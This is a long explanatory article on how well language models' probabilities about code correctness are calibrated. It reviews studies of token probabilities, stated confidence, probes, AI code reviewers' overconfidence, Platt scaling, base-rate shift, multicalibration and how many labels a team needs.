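Unlike a defect predictor, which needs a long record of past defects before it can score a change, a language model can attach a probability to code from a project it has never seen. One way to get this probability is from those the model calculates for each token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next. Another is to ask the model how likely the code is to be correct. In most tests, these probabilities have been far from the true success rates, and after correction many have ended up close to the base rate.

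### Five ways to get a number

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the code. If the model writes n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

average token probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

total probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.95, their average is 0.95 and their product is 0.60. With 100 such tokens, the average is still 0.95, but the product is 0.006. The product falls as code gets longer, while the average can stay high even if one token has a low probability. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) instead uses the lowest token probability in a line. In one of its examples, the only fault in a function is a single comparison operator.

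All three versions measure how predictable the code is, so a common mistake can score high. If much of a model's training code retries payments without checking whether the first attempt succeeded, the model may leave out that check and still assign a high probability to every token it writes.

A second way is to ask the model for a number. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked for a number between 0 and 1 and a reason in a separate call, after the model had written the code. In a variant, the model listed possible weaknesses before giving the number. The question has to match the label used to score the answer. For security, they told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but they labeled code secure only if it actually passed them, so a model that answered the question perfectly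 would still look overconfident.

The third signal is the probability that the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether the code is correct. Some of the probability goes to other tokens, such as a lower-case "true", so Spiess and colleagues also tested a normalised version:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If "True" gets 0.6, "False" gets 0.2 and everything else shares the remaining 0.2, normalising raises the confidence from 0.6 to 0.75.

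A fourth signal is agreement among repeated samples. Gros and Devanbu had the model write one main version of the code and then five more with some randomness. They scored each token in the main version by the share of the five that kept it, so a token kept in three scored 0.6. Siddiq and colleagues instead used the share of 20 samples that passed the tests. That share matches the success rate on each task because the same tests supply the labels. But it gives passing and failing attempts at a task the same score, and anyone who has the tests can run them on the code instead of relying on the score.

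Sampling requires a lot of compute for agents, which take many steps on each task. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes a method that requires less. A small second model scores the agent's text in one pass, and a linear model converts the scores into a probability that the next action will help with the task. Using that probability to screen actions cut execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points and token costs by 14 to 19%.

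The fifth signal, a probe, is a small model that uses a language model's internal activity as input. At each layer, the language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Gros and Devanbu's probe compresses each list to 32 numbers, keeps the largest value in each position across a line's tokens, and feeds the results to a logistic regression, which gives the probability that the line is correct. The probe must be trained on code with known errors. It can use activity from a model other than the one that wrote the code, such as a small open model processing code written by a closed one.

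| Signal | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average, total or lowest token probability | None | Token probabilities, which some closed models withhold |
| Stated number | One more call | Text only |
| Probability of "True" | One more call, with a one-word answer | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Several more generations, which can run in parallel | Text only |
| Probe | Little in use, but many labelled examples for training | Internal activity of the model, or of a smaller open one |

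### GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2

In 2024, Spiess and colleagues compared the first four kinds of signal, except agreement among samples, on three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex, and the open model CodeGen2. The models produced the 1,988 line completions described earlier and wrote functions for 164 exercises from the HumanEval benchmark and 880 from another, MBPP. They also repaired one-line bugs, 120 from the Defects4J dataset and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J. Code counted as correct if it passed tests, except in ManySStuBs4J, where a repair had to match the original fix exactly.

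The expected calibration error (ECE) of the average and total token probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 before correction. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on two of the five datasets.

| GPT-3.5's signal | Lines: raw ECE | Lines: raw skill | Lines: skill after Platt | HumanEval: raw ECE | HumanEval: raw skill | HumanEval: skill after Platt |
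|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Total probability | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| Stated number | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| "True", normalised | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Almost every raw signal does worse than always stating the base rate. Total probability is poorly calibrated on HumanEval because the functions are long. GPT-3.5 solved 65% of the exercises, so an ECE of 0.63 means that the total probability was close to zero for nearly all of them. It still helped distinguish better functions from worse ones, and after Platt scaling it was the best signal in the table.

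Across all the signals and datasets, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement came from bucket collapse, where uninformative scores are flattened to the base rate. For example, Platt scaling changed GPT-3.5's stated numbers for line completions to about 33% for every line, with a skill of 0.00. Only 18 of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and signal reached a skill of 0.05 after Platt scaling, and none of them used a stated number. For those 18, the average ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, so Platt scaling also improved calibration where the scores were informative.

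Two methods reached the best skill, 0.15. One was total probability on HumanEval. In the other, Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, told it which were correct, and then asked for "True" or "False" on a new one. Choosing the five examples at random made the raw skill worse, at −0.29. Choosing them for their textual similarity to the new case raised it to 0.08, and Platt scaling raised it further to 0.15, with an ECE of 0.02. This method requires past completions with known results, which a company could collect from its own tests.

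A correction learned on one task can also do great harm on another. When Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to total probability on line completions and applied it to whole functions, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Length probably explains much of this. On single lines, a total probability near zero is a bad sign, and the correction learns to treat it as one. On functions almost every total is near zero, while GPT-3.5 gets 65 to 72% of them right. Moving a correction between the two sets of function exercises, which have similar success rates, cost little: with the normalised "True" signal, skill went from 0.14 to 0.12. (Local Platt scaling, which fits the correction to groups of similar cases, is one response to this problem.)

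Platt scaling fits only two parameters, but it sometimes needed more than 64 labelled examples to achieve positive skill, and it kept improving as the number of examples grew into the hundreds.

### Models trained to classify code

AI code reviewers mostly read code they didn't write. Their nearest older equivalent is a classifier, a language model further trained to sort code into categories and give each category a probability.

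Zhou, Sha and Peng (2024), in *On Calibration of Pre-trained Code models*, tested five such models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, on four tasks. One was defect detection, in which the model decides whether a piece of code is defective. The others were classifying programs, spotting duplicated code and predicting exception types. The models tended to be overconfident. Temperature scaling helped when the test data resembled the training data, and so did label smoothing, which trains a model towards targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. When the test data differed from the training data, the overconfidence grew and both methods helped less.

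Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, repeated the exercise with larger models and asked whether calibration helps people decide which predictions to trust. They trained seven models, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, to sort 33,822 programs from the competition site CodeChef into four categories: no defect, wrong output, timeout and crash. The models were right 76 to 85% of the time. CodeBERT's probability for its chosen category had an ECE of 10%.

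Their version of temperature scaling raised the ECE to 11%. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because they divided the confidence score by the temperature, whereas the standard method divides the log-odds. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve, usually brought the ECE below 10%, and sometimes below 1%.

However, the corrected scores were hardly better at picking out reliable predictions. If a team accepts the most confident 60% of predictions and sends the rest to a human, a correction that keeps the scores in the same order lets through the same mistakes, because the team still accepts the same predictions. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this by setting aside more and more of the least confident predictions and averaging the accuracy of the remaining ones across these cutoffs. For the better signals, the average was 0.92 to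 0.93 both before and after correction.

Mutual information, a signal that isn't a probability, gives a clear example of bucket collapse. Its ECE for CodeBERT was 72%, and isotonic regression cut that to 0.1%. But across the models, the average accuracy of the predictions accepted using this signal was only 77% to 84%. Rejecting predictions at random would give about the same accuracy, since the models are right 76% to 85% of the time overall.

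### Single lines and tokens

A probability for a whole function gives a developer little idea of where to look. Gros and Devanbu tried to estimate one for each line and token. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from Alibaba attempted 1,775 programming problems and solved 46% and 34% respectively. When a solution failed, two stronger models wrote fixes, and the researchers kept the fix that passed all the tests with the fewest changes. They labeled the lines and tokens changed by this fix "wrong" and all the others "right". If neither model found a fix, they compared the failed solution with a reference solution where one existed.

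The table shows how well each signal predicted which of GPT-4o's lines would survive. The last column covers only problems from popular GitHub projects, the most realistic of the four sources. GPT-4o solved 24% of those problems.

| Signal for each line | Raw skill | Skill after Platt | AUC | Skill after Platt, GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
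| Agreement among samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Stated number | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The probes are the only signals with positive skill before correction, and they can work even with a very small model. They also did best on single tokens, where the smaller probe had a raw skill of 0.13. Their weakness shows in the last column, where probes trained only on the three other sources lost most of their skill.

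The raw skill of GPT-4o's stated numbers varied even more with the kind of problem. It was 0.37 on HumanEval exercises, better than most weather forecasts by the standard mentioned earlier. On the GitHub problems it was −0.98, so testing the method only on exercises would have been badly misleading.

Agreement among samples did well on the GitHub problems, but the labels there are doubtful. Of the 149 fixes to GPT-4o's code, 84 came from the reference solution, and these replaced 64% of the tokens on average. Many of the replaced lines may have been correct code, just written differently from the reference. A line that appears in five samples may just be the conventional way to write it, which would also make it more likely to appear in the reference solution. Gros and Devanbu also acknowledge that they had no untouched test set for their final choice of probe, so the figures may slightly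 overstate the probes' performance.

### Frontier models reviewing patches

The strongest evidence on more recent models comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then among the leading models, each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to real codebases, averaging 107 lines across four files. A second instance of the same model then read the task and the patch and stated the probability that the patch was correct. It could open and search files in the codebase but could not run anything. In another version, the reviewer was instructed to look for bugs first.

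| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that were correct | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average stated probability, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average stated probability, bug-finding review | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUC, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Skill, standard review | −0.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
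| Skill, bug-finding review | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.3 |

(The skill scores follow from the reported Brier scores and success rates.) Stated confidence was therefore still much too high in early 2026, and it carried little information. Gemini's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.51, which means it distinguished good patches from bad ones about as well as chance.

Looking for bugs helped in some cases. One failed patch was meant to make a book catalogue show a new identifier. The standard reviewer judged the one-line addition plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function left the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch 25%. Bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much as standard ones, $0.52 each against $0.23.

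For GPT, though, the bug-finding instructions lowered confidence in good and bad patches almost equally, by 11 and 12 percentage points. This is roughly what the shift b in Platt scaling does, and it can't improve the ranking of patches. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT's standard reviews, which cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. They take this as evidence that the new instructions added nothing for GPT. Rescaling doesn't make GPT a useful reviewer of these patches, though. GPT's AUC is only 0.58, so the rescaled probabilities are probably all close to 35%, another case of bucket collapse.

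Reading the patch may have made the models' predictions worse. All three had a higher AUC (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64) when they predicted success from the task and the codebase alone, before any patch existed. The differences are within the margin of error, but one would expect seeing the patch to clearly improve the predictions, and it did not for any model. Agreement between the models was not a good sign of accuracy either. Before seeing a patch, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

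Training a judge seems to help more than changing its instructions. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained an Alibaba model to judge whether a coding agent had solved its task, answering YES or NO, and used the normalised probability of YES as the score. The best version had an AUC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.08 on one agent's work, and 0.76 and 0.12 on a stronger agent's. The comparison with the prompted models isn't quite fair, because the tasks came from an easier benchmark and the judge read the agent's whole record of work, not just the patch.

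The judge also learned a base rate from its training data. When the data had two successes for every failure, its ECE was 0.08. With one success for every eight failures, the AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, but the ECE rose to 0.35. The agent solves about half its tasks, so a judge trained mostly on failures probably scored the agent's work too low. With only 500 training examples, the ECE was 0.48, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

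Newer models have since overtaken the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. There appear to be no published measurements of the calibration of current frontier models' stated probabilities in code review. The models have become much better at writing code. If they succeed more often, the same high probabilities would be closer to their actual success rates, even if the models were no better at telling their good patches from their bad ones.

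### Whether models favour their own code

In the main experiment of Kaddour and colleagues, each model reviewed patches from another instance of itself, but self-preference can't be the main cause of the high estimates. When they had GPT and Gemini review both their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, the average estimates were too high whoever had written the code. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches, which both models rated higher, were in fact correct more often on the full set of tasks.

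Earlier results were similar. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared how models judged their own functions and those of others. Of the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than it overrated other models' code, and the difference was slight. The judges generally overestimated the correctness of generated code.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) investigates the cause of self-preference. Models compared two solutions to a short Python problem, one their own and one by another model, without being told who wrote which. Both models judged the same pairs, so that any shared opinion about which solution was better would cancel out. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, clearly preferred its own code. That preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments, descriptions and type labels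 and gave the variables neutral names. Haiku seems to have favoured well-documented code, which it also tends to write. For a team whose AI reviewer and AI programmer come from the same company, neat comments on bad code may therefore be a bigger risk than favouritism.

### Running the tests

Kaddour and colleagues barred their reviewers from running code, so their results don't show how much tests would have helped. A failing test is much better evidence about a patch than whether it looks plausible. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), running code lets reviewers base the verdict on how the program behaves, but someone has to set up an environment for each project, while judging by reading takes less effort but is less reliable and sometimes swayed by style. Tests can also be wrong, and Shum and colleagues note that those taken from real projects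 are often too specific and some are unrelated to the problem.

Siddiq and colleagues generated 36,000 pieces of code with three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next) and found overconfidence throughout. The overconfidence was greater about whether the code worked than about whether it was secure. Filtering out code that failed its functional tests improved the calibration of the security estimates on self-contained tasks, but calibration got worse in larger codebases.

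Tests could also check a reviewer's individual claims. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, propose that a model that flags a function as faulty should also supply a fix, and that a program should then run both versions on the same tests. If the fix changes no test result, there is reason to doubt the fault, but it could still be real because the tests may not cover the case that triggers it.

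### From code to findings

None of these studies measures the finding probability, the chance that a particular review comment is right. Spiess and colleagues and Siddiq and colleagues measured confidence in code the model itself had written. Kaddour and colleagues, Shum and colleagues, and the classifier studies had models judge finished code, which is closer to review, but each verdict covered a whole program or patch. Gros and Devanbu's line probabilities come closest, because they would show a developer where a fault may be, though not what it is.

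We also can't infer the finding probability from these results, because the errors can run in opposite directions. A reviewer will miss faults if it overestimates the chance that a patch is correct, but raise false alarms if it overestimates the chance that its findings are real. Jin and Chen gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 700 short tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and they did so more often when they also had to explain the problem and write a fix. AI code reviewers do both, and any fault they describe in correct code is a false finding. But the models in the study answered only yes or no, so it can't show whether stated probabilities would have distinguished the false findings from the real ones.

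Some of these signals suit findings better than others. Token probabilities are the least promising, since there are many ways to word a comment about the missing payment check, and an unusual wording has a low probability even if the comment is right. To use a stated number or the probability of "True", one only has to change the question to whether the reported fault is real. A probe would need a large collection of findings with reliable labels. To measure agreement, one could run the review several times and count how often the same fault comes up. That avoids the problem of wording, but if the model misreads the code in the same way every time, the false finding gets a confidence of 100%.

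## Correcting probabilities when the code or the model changes

A team that recalibrates an AI reviewer fits the correction to past cases and applies it to future ones, which may be quite different. Defects may become rarer as a project matures. A team that wrote mostly Python may start writing Rust, or the supplier may replace the underlying model. Developers may also write code differently because of the reviewer.

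Suppose a reviewer reports a missing payment check 100 times, each time with a probability of 0.8, and 80 of those findings are real. Its probability is calibrated. In response to the comments, developers start adding the check before they submit their changes. If this prevents 60 of the 80 real cases and the reviewer still raises the same 20 false alarms, only 20 of its 40 findings are now real. The reviewer works as before, but because the code has improved, its 0.8 is now 30 percentage points too high.

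### Adjusting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a short formula can correct the scores. By Bayes' theorem,

odds given the score = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

The base-rate odds are r / (1 − r), where r is the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the share of real cases that get this score, divided by the share of unreal cases that get it. If the base rate moves from r₀ to r₁ and the likelihood ratio stays the same, dividing the new equation by the old one gives

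new odds = old odds × [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] / [r₀ / (1 − r₀)].

A defect predictor calibrated for a project where 30% of changes are defective might give a change a score of 0.60. The odds of a defect are then 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the project's base-rate odds are 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.4286. In a project where 5% of changes are defective, the base-rate odds are 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526. The corrected odds for that project are 1.5 × 0.0526 / 0.4286 ≈ 0.184, so the same score corresponds to a defect probability of 0.184 / 1.184 ≈ 0.16.

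*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) proposed this kind of adjustment for classifiers whose training data have a different mix of classes from the real world. It adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score (−2.1 in the example), so it is Platt scaling with the slope *a* fixed at 1.

The formula assumes that the distribution of scores has not changed among either the real cases or the unreal ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this situation from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the outcome for each input does not. Suppose half of a project's changes are small and half are large, 10% of the small ones and 40% of the large ones are defective, and a predictor gives exactly these probabilities. If nine in ten changes are now large, the base rate rises from 25% to 37%,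 but the predictions of 10% and 40% are still correct. The formula would wrongly raise the 40% to 54%. A team therefore has to know why its base rate changed before it applies the formula.

### Estimating the new base rate

The most direct way to estimate the new base rate is to label a random sample of recent changes. If experts find 10 defective changes among 200, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 9%. Across that interval, the corrected value of the 0.60 score ranges from 0.09 to 0.26, so even 200 labels leave considerable uncertainty.

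It is also possible to estimate the rate from unlabelled changes. Suppose the predictor in the example uses only two scores. In the old project, it gave 0.60 to 40% of changes and 0.10 to the rest. It follows that 80% of defective changes and 22.9% of clean ones got the higher score. If 25.7% of changes in the new project get the higher score, the new base rate is

(25.7 − 22.9) / (80 − 22.9) ≈ 5%.

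*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes this approach, which uses the classifier's known error rates. When defects are rare, a small change in those error rates can throw the estimate off badly. If 25% of the clean changes in the new project got the higher score instead of 22.9%, the calculation would give a defect rate of almost 9% when the true rate was still 5%.

Saerens and colleagues' method is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM). It adjusts every score to the current guess at the base rate, takes the average of the adjusted scores as the next guess, and repeats. In the example, the guess starts at 30%, falls to 23%, then 18%, then 15%, and eventually settles at 5%.

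*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM converges to the true rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that when nothing has changed, EM returns the old base rate it is given only if that rate equals the classifier's average score. If the classifier's scores are too high on average, using the share of real cases in the old labels as the base rate makes EM estimate a shift that never happened.

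Collecting labelled examples seems to be worth the effort. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, simulated changes in base rates on five collections of ordinary text. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options, EM lowered the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two collections with the highest initial error. It made no clear difference on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples lowered the error much further, even though those examples came from before the shift.

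### New inputs and new models

A base-rate adjustment is not enough when the inputs look different or a new model scores them, but an old correction may still be better than none. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on clean text, then converted the text to capital letters. The model's calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.26. The old correction reduced it to 0.17, which was 63% of the improvement from a new correction fitted on the capitals, which reduced it to 0.12. Switching from Python to Rust changes the input more than capitalizing text does, so a code reviewer's old correction could do considerably worse.

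After a model update, a probability of 0.8 may mean something entirely different, and the customer may not know about the update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents that adapt to an AI evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In May 2026, eight runs showed a strong link between the evaluator and the agents' preferences. In June, eight identical runs with the same dated version of the model all showed a link of exactly zero. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update. The zeros could also come from a fault in the setup, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's address were the same.

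*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled items and rerunning the model on them whenever the provider, model version or settings change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends recalibrating when the response format changes. In its example of a problem caused by ordinary software, an annotation tool read old files that had no confidence scores and gave every entry a confidence of 1.0.

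A team can use a fixed set to tell whether the model has changed, but it also needs labels on a sample of new findings to tell whether the code has changed.

### One correction for all code, or several

A single correction treats a score of 0.6 the same way whatever the code looks like. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested whether separate corrections for groups of similar code work better. They had 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, revise existing code in three tasks:

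- Program repair: fix 777 bugs that a static analyser had flagged in JavaScript and TypeScript.
- Vulnerability repair: fix 1,041 security faults in the same two languages, also flagged by a static analyser.
- Code refinement: revise code in nine languages to address 900 comments by human reviewers.

They used up to three labels. "Exact match" means the revision is identical to the reference solution, apart from spacing. "Edit progress" means it is at least closer to the reference than the original code was. "Checks passed", which they used only for vulnerabilities, means the analyser's warning disappears and no new one appears. Of the vulnerability fixes by Llama-3.1-70B, 10% matched exactly, 31% made progress and 73% passed the checks.

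Average token probabilities worked poorly because most tokens in a revision are copied or obvious, so the average obscures the few uncertain ones. After Platt scaling, all revisions fell into one of ten bins (bucket collapse) for 5 of the 14 models in program repair, judged by exact match, and for 11 in vulnerability repair, judged by whether checks passed. The lowest token probability did better, with scores covering 5 to 9 bins and an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 in program repair.

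The averages may have done poorly partly because of how the scaling was fitted. Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to raw probabilities, with a penalty on large values of a. The averages for right and wrong revisions mostly differed by only 0.01 to 0.03, so separating them would have needed a very large a. In code refinement, the averages ranked revisions slightly better than the lowest token probability did, perhaps because an unlikely token is often one of several good ways to answer a reviewer's comment.

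Local Platt scaling turns each task and its revision into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists. It then groups the training cases by their raw scores and these lists, and each cluster gets its own Platt correction. A new revision gets the correction of the cluster it falls into. If it fits no cluster, it gets either the global correction or none.

The table gives averages over the models, using the lowest token probability. The skill scores follow from the reported Brier scores and success rates.

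| Task and label | ECE, global | ECE, local | Skill, global | Skill, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, exact match | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Program repair, edit progress | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Vulnerability repair, edit progress | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerability repair, checks passed* | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Code refinement, exact match | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
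| Code refinement, edit progress | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

*Without two models whose global scores fell into a single bin.

Local corrections made little difference on the repair tasks. For vulnerability repair judged by edit progress, they lowered the ECE of only 5 of the 14 models and improved no model's Brier score. Some of the small gains may not be real, because Lin and colleagues appear to have chosen the clustering settings using results on the test data.

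Code refinement improved most, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of review comments. But much of the error on this task seems to come from a change in base rate. CodeLlama-70B matched the reference in 52% of test cases, but its average token probabilities were all low after correction, with a mean of about 21%, judging by the ECE of 0.31. The model had presumably done much worse on the training comments, which came from a noisier collection. Temperature scaling has no b, so it can't carry over a base rate from the training data in the same way. Its ECE on this model's lowest token probabilities was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for global Platt scaling.

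The local method may therefore have worked partly by avoiding a bad correction. In 24 of the 28 combinations of model and label for code refinement, its best setting left cases outside the clusters uncorrected. Lin and colleagues compared four scaling methods but did not try adjusting for the base rate, which would have been simpler.

### Calibration within groups

A tool can be calibrated overall and wrong about every language and every type of bug. Suppose a reviewer gives 200 findings a probability of 0.6, and 120 of them are real:

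| Real findings | Missing check | Concurrency bug | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
| Rust | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Both languages | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

The 0.6 probability is calibrated for the whole set, but it is 20 points too low for Python and 20 too high for Rust. It is also 15 points too low for missing checks and 15 too high for concurrency bugs, which involve several parts of a program running at once. Correcting it to 0.8 for Python and 0.4 for Rust would not change the errors by bug type.

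Multicalibration requires calibration in every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap:

P(y = 1 | stated probability is p, case is in group g) = p, for every p and every g.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average stated probability in each group match the share of findings that are real. One way to achieve it here is to add 0.2 for Python or subtract 0.2 for Rust, then add 0.15 for missing checks or subtract 0.15 for concurrency bugs. All four group averages are then correct. But Python findings about missing checks get a probability of 0.95 when only 90% of them are real, so the reviewer is still not multicalibrated.

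Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) believe their paper, *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, is the first to study multicalibration for code generation. They had three open models write ten solutions to each problem in three benchmarks, 171,420 samples in total, and used tests to label them. They grouped the samples by code complexity, length and programming language. The table shows the skill of one model, Qwen3-Coder, starting from an average of its token probabilities. LiveCodeBench contains Python contest problems, while MultiPL-E and McEval cover many languages.

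| Correction | LiveCodeBench | MultiPL-E | McEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Platt scaling | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Fixed shift for each group | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repeated correction of wide bins | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Repeated correction of narrow bins | 0.23 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

The last two methods find the group and score range with the largest error, correct it, and repeat. With narrow bins, some corrections are based on very few cases and fit noise in those cases. The wide-bin version avoids much of this overfitting, and it stops when results on separate data no longer improve.

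Grouping by programming language helped most, and grouping by complexity helped least. On McEval, Qwen3-Coder's probabilities for Rust had a root-mean-square error of about 75 percentage points. Platt scaling reduced this to 50 points, and the wide-bin method reduced it to 19. For Lua, the wide-bin method was no better than Platt scaling.

The best score in the study, a skill of 0.76 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, is less useful than it looks because that model mostly failed by producing no usable code, which one can probably detect from the length of the output. The evidence is also limited to models that write functions, and there appears to be no published test of multicalibration on review comments.

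### How many labels a team needs

Checking one stated probability takes fairly few labels. If the true share of correct findings at that probability is near 0.8, about 60 labelled findings are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points (with 95% confidence), and about 250 are enough to estimate it to within 5. Checking five probability levels in each of four programming languages to within 10 points takes 1,200 labels. At 15 minutes per finding, the time Forescout's researchers needed, that is 300 hours, and a model update could make much of the work obsolete.

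Group corrections need even more data. Lin and colleagues fitted their corrections on 1,600 to 1,900 examples. For code refinement, they found that choosing good clustering settings took another 20 to 40% of the new data, or 180 to 360 cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed grows at least roughly with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes at least about eight times as many.

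Large companies can collect more labels from ordinary use. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24.8 million code suggestions in programmers' editors, each labelled by whether the developer accepted it. A single Platt correction, fitted on about 20,000 separate examples, lowered the ECE from 0.30 to 0.09. But the corrected probabilities had a skill of −0.015, slightly worse than always predicting the average acceptance rate.

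Separate corrections for Java, Python and Kotlin were no better overall. Acceptance rates in the three languages were similar, at 23 to 28%, so a language correction had little to fix. Test results can differ far more between languages, so this finding may not contradict Campos and colleagues.

Starting from the pooled correction and adapting it to each developer raised the average skill to 0.020. Adapting it to each developer's work on each project gave an average of 0.013, but −0.040 where there was little activity, which is worse than the pooled correction. The gains are tiny even for the busiest users, and accepted code is not necessarily correct, but the pattern suggests that a small team should start with a correction based on pooled data and adapt it slowly.

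One way to do that is to borrow the slope a of a Platt correction from many teams and estimate only the shift b from the team's own findings. Another is to count the pooled result as a number of imaginary labels:

estimate = (real findings in own sample + m × pooled share) / (size of own sample + m).

If 70% of findings given a probability of 0.8 are real across all teams, and a small team has checked ten of its own and found nine real, then m = 40 adds the equivalent of 40 findings, 28 of them real, and gives the team an estimate of (9 + 28) / 50 = 0.74. The team's own data count for more as they accumulate. A supplier with many customers could choose m by measuring how much teams differ, and m should be smaller when they differ more.

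The pooled labels have to mean the same thing as the team's own. If the supplier counts a finding as real when a developer clicks "resolved", but the team counts it as real only after reproducing the failure, using the pooled labels will shift the team's estimates towards the probability that a developer clicks "resolved".

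## Vulnerabilities and the probability that code is safe

Recalibration needs labelled examples of faults, but there are very few labelled examples of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. Few functions contain one, and those that do usually behave normally until someone sends an input chosen to break them.

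*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cJSON, a library for reading data in the JSON text format. One of its functions turns a string of digits into a position in a list. It should stop at the first character that isn't a digit, but half of the check looked at the first character of the string every time instead of the current one, a bug fixed by changing a single token. With the bug, the string "12" still gives 12, but "1z" gives 84 because the function treats the letter as a very large digit. Position 84 may lie outside the list. Someone testing the function would naturally try 0, 7 and 12, which all work.

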